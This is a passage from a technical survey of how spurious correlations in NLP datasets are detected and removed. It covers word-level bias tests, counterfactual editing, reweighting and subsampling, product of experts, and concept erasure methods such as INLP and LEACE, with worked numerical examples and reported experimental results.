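Detecting a bias of r = 0.1 takes about 8,900 occurrences of a word. With three equally common labels, detecting the bias of a word that occurs with one of them half the time would take about 200. The test can therefore find a slight bias in a common word but only a strong one in a rare word, so a word may pass only because it is rare.

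When Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, they found far more artifacts than earlier work had. Earlier researchers had ranked words by how strongly they predict a label, which favours rare words that appear almost entirely with one label, and had then picked a frequency cutoff by hand. The test also catches common words that only slightly favour one label. "For" and "to" had the highest z-scores for neutral, and "there" had the highest for entailment. The neutral result fits the earlier finding that neutral hypotheses often add a purpose.

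To test whether such slight biases affect a classifier, they gave one-word inputs to an ALBERT model (a smaller relative of BERT) trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z with the 50 lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was only 2.2 points for a RoBERTa model. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers admit, and a model may treat the same word differently in a full sentence.

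The test cannot distinguish irrelevant features from necessary ones. It flags both "cat" and "nobody", so someone still has to check how each flagged feature affects the label.

### Editing texts until the word is uninformative

One way to remove an artifact is to make small changes to existing texts, relabel them and use the results as new data. Gardner and colleagues ask when the edited texts will be free of the original bias. Let s be the probability that an edit changes the label, and e the probability that a word found in the edited text was not in the original. If these quantities are independent of each other and of which words a text contains, the share of label 1 among edited texts with the word is

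[1 − r(s − es + e/2)] / (2 − r).

It equals one half only if the original data had no bias, the word is always newly inserted, or s = ½. Only the last is practical, so an editor should aim to change the label about half the time.

Suppose r = 0.5, so two thirds of the original texts with some word are positive, and suppose the edits keep the word. If every edit reverses the label, one third of the edited texts with the word are positive, so in those texts the word predicts the negative label as strongly as it predicted the positive label in the originals. If half of the edits reverse the label, half of the edited texts with the word are positive.

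Gardner and colleagues checked this on existing edits of two datasets. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, the median word had an edit sensitivity s of 0.43. Many words in the original questions predicted the answer "yes", but almost none in the edited questions predicted either answer. In the IMDb film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals, probably because an editor turning praise into criticism replaces "great" with "terrible", and both words keep their usual labels.

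The IMDb edits also violate the formula's independence assumption, because the editors chose the new words to fit the new label. Gardner and colleagues concede that no human editor could satisfy these conditions, and offer the result as a guideline for monitoring edits. The result does not show whether training on such edited pairs makes a classifier more robust.

In a balanced NLI dataset with three labels, a phrase is independent of the label only if each label makes up one third of the examples containing that phrase. Román Jaimes rewrote the premises of hypotheses with highly predictive phrases, but he aimed to reduce the predicted label's share to one half, which is not enough. If all the rewrites of a phrase received the same new label, the phrase would still rule out the third one.

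### Balancing by dropping or reweighting examples

A developer who already knows which feature to neutralise can do so without writing any new text. Let S be the feature. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, define balanced data by giving each example the weight

w(y, s) = p(y) p(s) / p(y, s).

The weighted frequency of each combination is then p(y, s) · w(y, s) = p(y) p(s), so the label and the feature are independent in the weighted data. The weights don't change the overall frequencies of the labels or of the feature, or the mix of texts within each combination.

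Suppose a collection has 1,000 film reviews, of which 200 mention "Titanic":

| Reviews | Number | Calculation | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "Titanic", positive | 160 | (0.5 × 0.2) / 0.16 | 0.625 | 100 |
| With "Titanic", negative | 40 | (0.5 × 0.2) / 0.04 | 2.5 | 100 |
| Without "Titanic", positive | 340 | (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.34 | 1.18 | 400 |
| Without "Titanic", negative | 460 | (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.46 | 0.87 | 400 |

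Before weighting, 80% of the reviews that contain "Titanic" and 42.5% of the others are positive. After weighting, both shares are 50%. Equalising the labels overall would have changed nothing, because the collection already had 500 positive and 500 negative reviews.

The developer can multiply each example's loss by its weight or draw examples with probabilities proportional to the weights. Subsampling removes examples instead. Cutting the 160 positive "Titanic" reviews to 40 and the 460 negative reviews without the title to 340 leaves 760 reviews in which the label is independent of the title. Cutting every group to 40 also makes them independent but leaves only 160 reviews.

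The best method depends partly on the model. A large network can fit nearly every training example, and all the losses are then close to zero, so multiplying some of them by 2.5 has little effect. Schrouff and colleagues mention this risk and the greater variance of reweighting, and they mostly subsampled in their own experiments. Both methods make the rare examples count for much more, including any that annotators mislabelled. In the "!!" data, if the labels are equally common overall and the remaining tenth of the marked examples is split evenly between the other two labels, a marked neutral example gets a weight of 0.37 and a marked entailment or contradiction example gets 6.7.

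### Product of experts

A related method leaves the data as they are and gives the classifier a partner that already knows the correlation. The developer first trains a small model b that predicts the label from the feature alone. The main classifier f reads the whole text, and training fits the normalised product

p(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · b(y | s)

to the labels. After training, the developer discards b and uses f alone.

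The "Titanic" reviews show why this discourages f from learning the correlation. Suppose f starts out giving each label a probability of 0.5. In ordinary training, each example pushes f towards the correct label with a strength of 1 minus the probability f gives that label, which is 0.5 here. The 160 positive reviews outweigh the 40 negative ones by 160 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.5 = 60, so f learns to treat "Titanic" as a sign of a positive review. In the product, b already gives "positive" a probability of 0.8, so each positive review pushes with a strength of 0.2 and each negative one with 0.8. The totals are 160 × 0.2 = 32 and 40 × 0.8 = 32, so they cancel.

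Multiplying the two predictions is the correct way to combine the evidence if the labels are equally common and the core features are independent of S once we know the label. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, note that many remedies rely on the same conditional independence. This assumption is plausible for "!!", whose placement depended only on the label, but false for negation, because positive reviews with "not" tend to contain a negative adjective ("not bad") and those without it tend to contain a positive one. The product then overstates or understates the combined evidence from the two models, although f can still learn what "not bad" means because its input is the whole text.

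### When balanced data are enough

Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing works if the balanced data meets two conditions. The part of the text that is causally unconnected with S must contain all the text's information about the label, and that part must be independent of S among texts with the same label. The best classifier for the balanced data then remains the best, with the same expected loss, however the association between S and the label changes. These conditions typically hold when the label affects the text and the association is purely spurious, as with "!!".

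In their experiments with images of digits, the task was to tell small digits from large ones, and the spurious feature was coloured noise at the top of the image. A model trained on data in which colour predicted the label was 93.7% accurate on similar data and 71.7% accurate on data in which colour and label were unrelated. A model trained on balanced data was 87.1% and 88.0% accurate on the same two kinds of data.

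The researchers then let the colour depend on both the label and a hidden binary factor Z, using one colour when either was 1 and the other colour when both were 0. They balanced the label against Z. Accuracy on data without the association was 67.2%, and it was zero for the worst combination of label and factor. This happened because the colour still predicted the label, even though Z did not. If the label and Z are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, every image with the "both 0" colour has the label 0, and two thirds of the others have the label 1.

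The same problem arises in language whenever a balanced feature combines with others. In the toy grammar of dishes and adjectives, for example, negation can be independent of the label, yet a classifier can be right nine times in ten by using the adjective and ignoring "wasn't".

Balancing is also less suitable when readers assign labels to existing texts. Schrouff and colleagues trained BERT to predict whether an Amazon review was helpful, adding artificial suffixes to common words as the spurious feature. A classifier trained with only the labels balanced scored 65.8% on data with the same association between suffix and label as its training data, and 55.8% on data where the two were unrelated. One trained on data balanced jointly for suffix and label scored 57.4% and 58.3%, respectively. They describe the lower accuracy on the training distribution as a serious drawback, but most of the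 drop probably came from losing the benefit of the suffix. On data without the association, the jointly balanced classifier did slightly better, and its accuracy on the worst group rose from 9% to 40%.

### Combining balancing with a penalty

Combining balanced data with a penalty on predictions that depend on the feature can backfire when the text affects the label, because balancing disturbs other relationships in the data.

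In the earlier example, readers mark all book reviews and all detailed reviews as helpful. If there are 1,000 reviews and half of those of each sentiment are detailed, a classifier that uses only detail satisfies f(X) ⊥ S, where S is sentiment. Balancing helpfulness against sentiment gives each of the 450 positive helpful reviews a weight of 0.83 and each of the 300 negative helpful ones a weight of 1.25. Both groups contain 250 detailed reviews, so after weighting, 42% of all positive reviews and 62.5% of all negative ones are detailed. The marginal penalty was right for the original data, but it would now discourage the classifier from using detail.

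Schrouff and colleagues prove that this can happen in general, and they observed it with the helpfulness classifier. The marginal penalty alone made accuracy stable across different associations between the feature and the label. On balanced data, medium strengths of the same penalty made accuracy less stable, and accuracy was lower overall. The conditional penalty, which compares predictions within each label, does not have this problem when the label affects the text. In the experiment with the two-factor colour, using the conditional penalty on balanced data markedly improved accuracy on the worst group.

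If accuracy on one group remains low after balancing, the effect of a penalty can suggest why. Schrouff and colleagues balanced photographs of celebrities so that hair colour no longer predicted gender. This raised accuracy on the worst group from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall 84%. When they instead applied the conditional penalty to the original data, worst-group accuracy fell to 15%. They took this as a sign of another, unbalanced confounder, since a penalty can push a classifier towards another shortcut.

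### Words that should predict the label

The features discussed so far are ones the developer wants to neutralise. But Gardner and colleagues' definition covers every word, including words whose correlation with the label comes from the language itself.

If 900 of 1,000 reviews containing "amazing" are positive, and positive and negative labels are equally common overall, balancing gives each negative review with the word nine times the weight of a positive one. This increases the influence of negated and sarcastic uses, which may help the classifier interpret them. But the classifier will also underestimate how likely an ordinary review containing "amazing" is to be positive when the rest of the text is ambiguous.

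Gardner and colleagues accept that exploiting the word is useful for a system meant to classify reviews accurately. They object to it when the purpose is to build or test a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Whether to make the assumption therefore depends partly on what the classifier is for, so a developer cannot decide by inspecting the data alone.

Some correlations come from grammar, and even a test of understanding should allow them. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" attaches to the verb, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" attaches to the noun. Gardner and colleagues found that many pairs of verb and preposition predict the attachment in a collection of English web text, but they mention in a footnote that some of these correlations are not artifacts. For example, a phrase with "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or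 idiosyncratic constructions, so "have" and "of" together nearly guarantee that the phrase attaches to the noun. To balance the labels for this pair, a developer would have to fill half of its examples with sentences that almost nobody writes.

### Balancing too little and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept the premise that context can reverse the contribution of any word, and argue that it leads much further than single words. They give a training set of four phrases:

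| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the competency condition. But a model can fit it by memorising the four pairs of words. It may then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good", and it can only guess at "good" on its own. Balancing single words is not enough, and the same argument applies to balancing pairs, triples and longer expressions.

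Balancing pairs of words as well as single words would remove too much signal. In the xor function, each input alone can be uninformative although the pair determines the output. Balancing the pairs means adding every pair again with the opposite output, which leaves nothing to learn. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest document makes each whole document equally likely to have any label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and keeps enough signal, and whether an algorithm could find it.

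They add that researchers had been trying for years to reach such a level by filtering. The builders of several benchmarks discarded examples that were easy for an existing model, but stronger models then learned subtler patterns in what remained. The best initial score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense built this way, was 47%, and later models reached 93%. The newer models may also have become better at commonsense reasoning, so the rising scores do not prove that they relied on spurious correlations.

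They also object that perfect balance would be undesirable even if it were possible. People leave most context unstated, and readers fill it in with default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. When they wrote in 2022, the default answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" was "Joe Biden", but a text about 2019 or about *The West Wing* requires a different answer. A model that has unlearned every default cannot fill in missing context. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think a model should not use as defaults.

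Instead of more balancing, Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend three existing ideas:

- adding training texts rich in negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor, so that the model learns how context changes meaning;
- letting a model abstain or ask for more information when the text does not determine the label;
- training on few examples or none, so that the model has less chance to pick up the habits of a dataset's annotators.

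To illustrate the second, they gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought". The surprise could have been pleasant or unpleasant, but the classifier labeled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence. They concede that one example does not establish how common the problem is. Few-shot training is not a complete remedy either, because a model can learn spurious correlations from its pretraining text.

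Gardner and colleagues could answer much of this from their paper. They never propose to balance every combination of words. They call the definition of a simple feature somewhat arbitrary, treat single words as the uncontroversial case, and want the information about the label to lie in combinations of words, as in the xor example. The point about defaults is compatible with their distinction between a useful classifier and a test of understanding. But they have no answer to the four phrases, because a model can satisfy their condition on the training data and still depend on shortcuts.

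The argument matters less to a developer who wants to neutralise one known feature than to someone who hopes to clean a whole dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation. The main danger for the developer is that balancing one feature can unbalance another, so the word test is worth repeating on the balanced data.

### Balanced labels, different skills

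Even when balancing removes the correlation completely, the classifier may handle examples with and without the feature differently. Joshi and colleagues expect this for necessary features but not for irrelevant ones. For example, an NLI pair with high word overlap may take different skills to classify from one with low overlap, because the feature combines with other words to determine the label. Movie titles are irrelevant to sentiment, so a review that mentions "Titanic" takes the same skills to classify as one that mentions "Ip Man".

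They tested the prediction on the running example. They divided MultiNLI into high-overlap and low-overlap pairs, and subsampled the training examples so that the three labels were equally common in each group. They then trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on both. They did the same with hypotheses that ended in "!!" and those that did not.

Accuracy was about the same in both groups for "!!" but differed greatly for overlap. Models trained on the high-overlap pairs did badly on the low-overlap ones, especially on entailments, even though overlap could not predict the label in their training data.

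Joshi and colleagues explain this by the different skills the two groups require. With high overlap, recognising an entailment often depends on the meaning of a single word, as when "It stayed cold for the whole week" entails "It stayed cold for the entire week". With low overlap, it may require knowledge of the world, as when "He lives in the northern part of Canada" entails "He stays in a cold place". Training a model only on high-overlap pairs gives it little pressure to learn the second skill. The model may also learn that a new word in the hypothesis usually breaks the entailment, which is true of high-overlap pairs unless the word is a synonym.

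The experiment shows that equal label frequencies are not enough to make a classifier equally good at both groups, and that the developer also needs enough examples of each combination of label and overlap. It doesn't show that balancing fails to help with overlap, because ordinary balancing, unlike this experiment, would keep both groups in the training set and so include some low-overlap entailments.

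Joshi and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why balancing often helps with necessary features. The rare combinations of feature and label tend to contain constructions that are hard to learn, such as double negation in a positive review. Balancing gives these combinations more weight, so the model gets more training on these constructions, but it cannot supply constructions that the dataset lacks. Joshi and colleagues suggest collecting more examples of the rare patterns or using larger models.

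### Balancing in recent experiments

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly combines balancing with other techniques, and its results depend heavily on the task. Ravuru and Srivastava compared several remedies on BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, using features proposed by a language model to define the groups. For NLI, they trained on MultiNLI and tested on HANS, a challenge set where word overlap is misleading and guessing scores 50%. BERT scored about 52% after ordinary training and 65% with a product of experts combined with group weights. RoBERTa rose from 74.5% to about 78.6%. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points, but its HANS score varied by more than four points between runs. Even after the improvement, BERT got about a third of HANS wrong, as one would expect if the rare constructions are hard to learn.

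The same study also tested freezing a trained model and refitting only its last layer on balanced groups. For NLI, this did not improve on ordinary training, and it lowered BERT's score on MultiNLI by 3.4 points. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels, it worked better than all the other remedies, raising BERT's accuracy on the worst combination of label and identity group from 59% to 72%, compared with 66% for a product of experts. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that refitting the last layer cannot correct for overlap and similar patterns because information about them is spread through the frozen network and across three labels.

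They also balanced IMDb reviews against words that predict sentiment, like "amazing". Accuracy was 92.1% after ordinary training, 91.9% after refitting the last layer and 92.0% with a product of experts. Giving up these correlations therefore lowered a pretrained BERT's accuracy by at most 0.2 points on full reviews, which usually contain plenty of other evidence. This was a single run, and accuracy could fall more on short or ambiguous texts.

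*Let Samples Speak* (2025) finds the under-represented groups by clustering the examples, so nobody has to label the feature, and then trains a new classifier on balanced samples. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 68.1% to 73.1% on MultiNLI and from 57.1% to 79.5% on CivilComments, while average accuracy fell by 1.7 and 5.2 points, respectively. The method also transforms the model's internal features before balancing, so balancing may not account for the whole gain.

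Weights that equalise the labels across groups can improve the results of another training method. In 2022, Chen and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI with invariant risk minimization, dividing the data into groups within which a model of the spurious features could not predict the label. Accuracy on HANS was 64.3% without the weights and 69.1% with them, compared with 64.9% after ordinary training. The same weights did not help with groups formed by an older method. Scores varied by one to three points between runs.

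In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned larger language models on mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents, with a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data. Performance was often, but not always, worse at 90%, and none of the three training methods they compared was the most robust on every task. This evidence is indirect because they varied the strength of the pattern rather than balancing a fixed dataset. The results suggest that weakening a correlation before fine-tuning will often help such models, but that a developer should measure the gain on the task at hand.

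## Removing the feature from the model's representation

Balancing changes a classifier's training data, but the classifier can still store the feature S in its internal representation φ(X). To keep S out of the representation, a developer can either train the model not to store it or edit the representation after training. Both methods rely on the representation assumption, that φ(X) can be independent of S and still be useful for the task.

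### Training the model against a probe

Adversarial removal trains three parts together. An encoder φ turns a text into its representation, a classifier c predicts the label from the representation, and an adversary a, which is a probe, predicts the feature from it. The objective is

min over φ and c, max over a: E[ℓ(c(φ(X)), Y)] − λ E[ℓ(a(φ(X)), S)].

Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the adversary to lower its loss, which raises the expression because that loss is subtracted. The second updates the encoder and the classifier to lower the expression, so that the encoder keeps information about the label and discards whatever the adversary was using. If half of the texts have the feature, an adversary that can only guess has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

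A loss of 0.69 does not prove that the feature is gone. The adversary may have lagged behind the encoder during training, and a new probe trained on the finished representation may do better. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) recounts that later work judged adversarial methods unsuccessful at removing concepts. Many researchers then turned to the easier goal of preventing linear classifiers from predicting the feature. RLACE is a linear form of the adversarial game. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as a game between a linear predictor and a linear transformation of limited rank.

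### Projecting out one direction at a time

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) works on a finished representation:

1. Train a linear probe with weights w to predict S from the representation x.
2. Remove the part of every representation that lies along w: x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w.
3. Train a new probe on the results and project again, until a new probe can only guess.
4. Refit the last layer to predict the label from what remains.

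For example, suppose the representation has two coordinates and half of the texts have the feature. Texts with the feature have a mean of (2, 1), and texts without it have a mean of (−2, −1). Within each group, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1 respectively. The best linear probe is then w = (1, 2), which classifies about 92% of the texts correctly. It gives the second coordinate more weight because each group is less spread out along it.

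For a text at (3, 1), both w·x and w·w are 5, so the projection moves the text to (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). The old probe now gives every projected text a score of zero. But the group averages still differ, at (1.2, −0.6) and (−1.2, 0.6), and a new probe classifies about 77% of the texts correctly. A second projection removes that difference, along with the only remaining dimension. A representation with 1,024 dimensions would have many left, but each round still removes one, along with any information about the label that it contains.

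### Removing the feature in one step

INLP needs the second round because it moves texts along the probe's weights, when the groups differ along the line between their averages. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that the averages are all that matters to a linear probe. No linear probe can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of S:

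E[φ(X) | S = s] = E[φ(X)] for every s.

If all the groups have the same average representation, a linear probe with a convex loss does no better than a constant prediction. This is because the probe's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average representation, and its average loss over the group is at least the loss at that average output. Conversely, if the averages differ, adding a small linear term in the direction of the difference to a constant prediction lowers the cross-entropy loss.

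Many linear edits meet this condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least, as measured by the average squared distance. It rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and none correlate, projects out the directions that correlate with S, and undoes the rescaling. As a formula,

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X]),

where W does the rescaling, W⁺ reverses it, and P projects onto the directions that correlate with S after rescaling.

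In the two-dimensional example, this amounts to moving each text along m = (2, 1), the line between the averages, until the probe's score is zero:

x′ = x − (w·x / w·m) m.

Here w·m is 4, so the text at (3, 1) moves to (3, 1) − 1.25 × (2, 1) = (0.5, −0.25). Both group averages move to (0, 0), so the condition holds after one step, with one dimension left. For any feature with two values, LEACE removes at most one dimension. LEACE estimates the averages from a sample, so the guarantee holds for that sample but only approximately for new texts.

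### What a nonlinear reader can still recover

Equal averages do not make the feature undetectable. Suppose a model represents four phrases by three numbers:

| Phrase | Adjective | Negation | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| not good | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| bad | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| not bad | −1 | 1 | 1 |

If the phrases are equally common, LEACE deletes the negation column and leaves the other two unchanged. The adjective and sentiment columns each average zero both with and without a negation, so a linear probe for negation does no better than chance. But a nonlinear probe can still detect negation every time by comparing the two columns, because their signs are opposite exactly when the phrase contains a negation.

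*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is large in real models. The study used photographs of faces and applied LEACE to the representations of four image models, for 85 pairs of a label and an attribute to erase. A reader's score was the chance that it ranked a random image with the attribute above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. On new images, linear readers averaged between 0.54 and 0.55, depending on the model, and small neural networks averaged between 0.86 and 0.90.

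A nonlinear trace of the feature may do little harm if the classifier's last layer is linear and the developer refits that layer after erasure. The trace matters more when the developer erases the feature at an earlier layer, because later nonlinear layers can reconstruct the feature. Belrose and colleagues therefore also propose applying LEACE to every layer in turn.

### Keeping the information about the label

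When the label correlates with the feature, a representation cannot exclude all information about the feature and still keep all information about the label. Recent work has therefore looked at what to give up.

SPLICE (later SPLINCE), by Holstege and colleagues, adds a second condition to LEACE by requiring that the covariance between the representation and the label stay unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the label varies only with the first coordinate. SPLICE then moves each text along (2, 1), as LEACE does, but stops where the second coordinate is zero. The text at (3, 1) ends at (1, 0) instead of at (0.5, −0.25), where LEACE puts it.

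The choice between LEACE and SPLICE often makes no difference to a classifier. Both methods move a text along the same line, so they merge the same texts. In the example, SPLICE gives LEACE's results on a different scale, moving a text at (1, 2) to (−3, 0), while LEACE moves it to (−1.5, 0.75). Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier refitted without regularization (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either method. The choice matters only if the developer refits with regularization or keeps the old last layer.

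They tested both situations on text. For regularized refitting, they erased gender and predicted whether a biography was a professor's, and they erased language and predicted whether a comment was toxic. SPLICE's advantage over LEACE in both overall and worst-group accuracy grew with the strength of the correlation in the training data.

With the last layer frozen, Holstege and colleagues erased occupational stereotypes from Llama language models and measured the odds that a model continued a sentence with "he" rather than "she". In Llama 2 7B, one more point on a stereotype score multiplied these odds by 3.59 before erasure, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLICE. One more point on a score for factual gender, which separates "waiter" from "waitress", multiplied them by 15.71 before erasure, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLICE. In Llama 3 8B, the multipliers for factual gender were 19.02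 before erasure, 7.68 after LEACE and 13.43 after SPLICE. SPLICE therefore kept more of the factual information than LEACE in both models, but its multiplier was above the original in Llama 2 and below it in Llama 3. They concede that they have no theory of when preserving the covariance helps.

He and colleagues argue that the target is wrong when the label and the feature correlate. They studied chest radiographs in which the label was a collapsed lung and the feature was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. LEACE forces any linear score to have the same average with and without a tube. If a collapsed lung raises the score by d in each group, then among images with the same label, those with a tube must score 0.77d lower on average. The marginal penalty on predictions can force a similar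 offset.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalizes the averages only among examples with the same label. In this table, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing:

| Representation | Diagnosis, linear reader | Diagnosis, small neural network | Detecting the tube among images with the same diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.870 |
| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.897 | 0.771 |
| TC-LEACE | 0.865 | 0.903 | 0.767 |

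LEACE reduced a linear reader's performance far more than TC-LEACE did, and it hid the tube no better among radiographs with the same diagnosis. After LEACE, the linear reader was also worse at recognising treated cases than untreated ones. The evidence is limited to images, and few radiographs showed a tube without a collapsed lung. On the faces, where most of the correlations were weak, the advantage of TC-LEACE over all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

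For a necessary feature, the effect of within-label erasure depends on what the representation already contains. Among the positive phrases in the table, "good" and "not bad" differ in both adjective and negation, as do the negative phrases. Within-label erasure therefore deletes both columns and leaves the sentiment, which is all the classifier needs. If the representation contained only the adjective and the negation, to be combined in a later layer, the same erasure would leave nothing.

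### Removing word overlap and "!!" from an NLI model

Joshi and colleagues used INLP to test the representation assumption on the running case. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI data subsampled to make the label independent of the feature, then applied INLP to the model's representation of each pair. Over successive rounds, they trained two linear classifiers on the remaining representation, one to predict the feature and one to predict the NLI label. They report label accuracy mainly for the minority group, such as pairs with high overlap that are not entailments, because erasure affected this group most.

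Word overlap was hard to remove. The probe's accuracy fell substantially only at around 300 rounds. Accuracy on the minority group fell sharply at the same time, and average accuracy fell less. Removing "!!" did not significantly affect label accuracy. While negation was being removed, label accuracy stayed much higher than it did for word overlap through most of the process, then dropped suddenly.

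Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to composite features. A model that classifies "not good" correctly must represent the combination, and a probe can detect "not" in that representation. Removing every trace of "not" therefore also removes the combination, which the classifier needs. The same applies to overlap, because a new word in the hypothesis has different implications when all the other words match the premise than when none do. But nothing in the task combines with "!!", so removing it leaves the rest of the representation intact.

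The experiment supports this account but does not show that the loss was inevitable. The data were balanced, so the proof that a feature-free representation must lose information about the label does not apply. In the table of four phrases, one projection prevents a linear classifier from detecting negation but leaves the sentiment intact, even though the sentiment depends on the combination. The loss in RoBERTa must therefore also depend on how the network had stored overlap. Three hundred rounds remove about 300 of the 1,024 dimensions, and some of those evidently contained information about both overlap and the label. A method that removes fewer dimensions, such as LEACE, might have caused a smaller loss. Joshi and colleagues also suggest that a model without the feature may solve the easy majority examples but do worse on the minority examples.

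### Debiased models can make the feature easier to read

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that when a classifier stops relying on a shortcut, the feature behind it often becomes easier to extract from the representation.

They trained BERT with several methods that use a second, biased model, including product of experts and debiased focal loss. Debiased focal loss multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the biased model assigns to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example's weight is 0.01 if p = 0.9 and 0.49 if p = 0.3.

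Mendelson and Belinkov then trained linear probes on the representations and measured compression, which reflects how difficult the feature is to extract as well as how often the probe is right. Compression is based on the length of a message that gives the feature's value for each text to a receiver who already has the representations. If half of the texts have the feature, the message takes one bit per text without a probe. A good probe shortens the message, because values that it predicts correctly and confidently need few bits. Compression is the length without the probe divided by the length with it, including the bits needed to learn the probe from examples. A compression of 1 means that the probe could not extract the feature, and a compression of 4 means that the message took a quarter of a bit per text.

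For word overlap on MultiNLI, compression was 1.9 in BERT before fine-tuning, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, and between 3.6 and 4.9 after the debiasing methods. Meanwhile, accuracy on the HANS examples where the overlap shortcut fails rose from 38.9% to between 53% and 75%. Strengthening the debiasing by raising γ from 1 to 4 also raised compression.

Mendelson and Belinkov compared robustness and compression across models for seven combinations of dataset and feature. The correlation was positive in six, from 0.29 to 0.76, and was −0.26 for negation on MultiNLI. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, so its exact size means little. On SNLI, two of the methods improved robustness to overlap without raising compression. Still, none of the results suggest that these methods remove the feature. Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that unbiased predictions are poor evidence of unbiased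 representations, but they add that a more readable feature is not necessarily a fault.

### Why the feature stays

Joshi and colleagues use their account of composite features to explain this puzzle. Training that discourages the overlap shortcut pushes the model to learn how overlap combines with the rest of the pair, and a probe can detect overlap from those combinations. If this is right, an irrelevant feature should behave differently.

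They first tested this on artificial sequences of ten symbols drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000. In the first task, the label was 1 if the first two symbols were identical, and the presence of the symbol "2" was irrelevant. In the second, the label was 1 if either the first two symbols were identical or a "2" was present, but not both. This is the xor function again, so removing the "2" reverses the label. For each task, they trained small recurrent networks (LSTMs) on datasets that varied in how strongly the "2" correlated with the label. As the correlation weakened, the "2" became harder to read from the representation in the first task, but in the second it stayed easy to read even at zero correlation.

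They then measured compression in RoBERTa-large on the NLI data. Group DRO, in the last row, trains the model to minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss.

| Training | Word overlap | Negation | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |

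Overlap and negation stayed as easy to extract as before or became easier, as the account predicts. Joshi and colleagues' summary that debiasing makes the "!!" feature harder to extract is true of three methods, but not of debiased focal loss, where compression rose from 47.6 to 48.5.

The weights may explain this exception. If the biased model sees only the marks and γ is 2, the neutral 90% of the marked examples have a total weight of 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009, and the other 10% have about 0.1 × 0.95² = 0.09. The marked examples that are not neutral then outweigh the neutral ones ten to one, so the marks still predict the label, but in the opposite direction. Joshi and colleagues do not test this explanation, and a change of 0.9 may also be due to chance.

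After subsampling, "!!" was harder to extract but still present in the representation. A linear probe detected it with 97.7% accuracy, and the compression of 10.2 is well above any of the figures for overlap. The marks are a fixed string that a pretrained model can recognise easily, and ordinary fine-tuning puts little pressure on the model to discard them. The evidence suggests that the two features respond differently to a weaker correlation, but it does not show that debiasing removes an irrelevant feature from the representation.

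### When removal costs accuracy with no core information lost

Erasure can reduce accuracy by damaging core features, but *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that accuracy can fall even when the core features stay intact. Khani and Liang remove the spurious feature from the input and leave everything else unchanged. Accuracy falls because a model with more weights than training examples can fit its data in many ways, and removing a feature changes which of those fits training selects.

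In their simplest example, the core features z₁ and z₂ determine the target, y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and also the spurious feature, s = z₁ + αz₂. There is one training example, with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Training selects the weights that fit this example with the smallest sum of squares:

- Without s, the model is ŷ = 2z₁, with a sum of squares of 4.
- With s, the model is ŷ = z₁ + s, with a sum of squares of 2.

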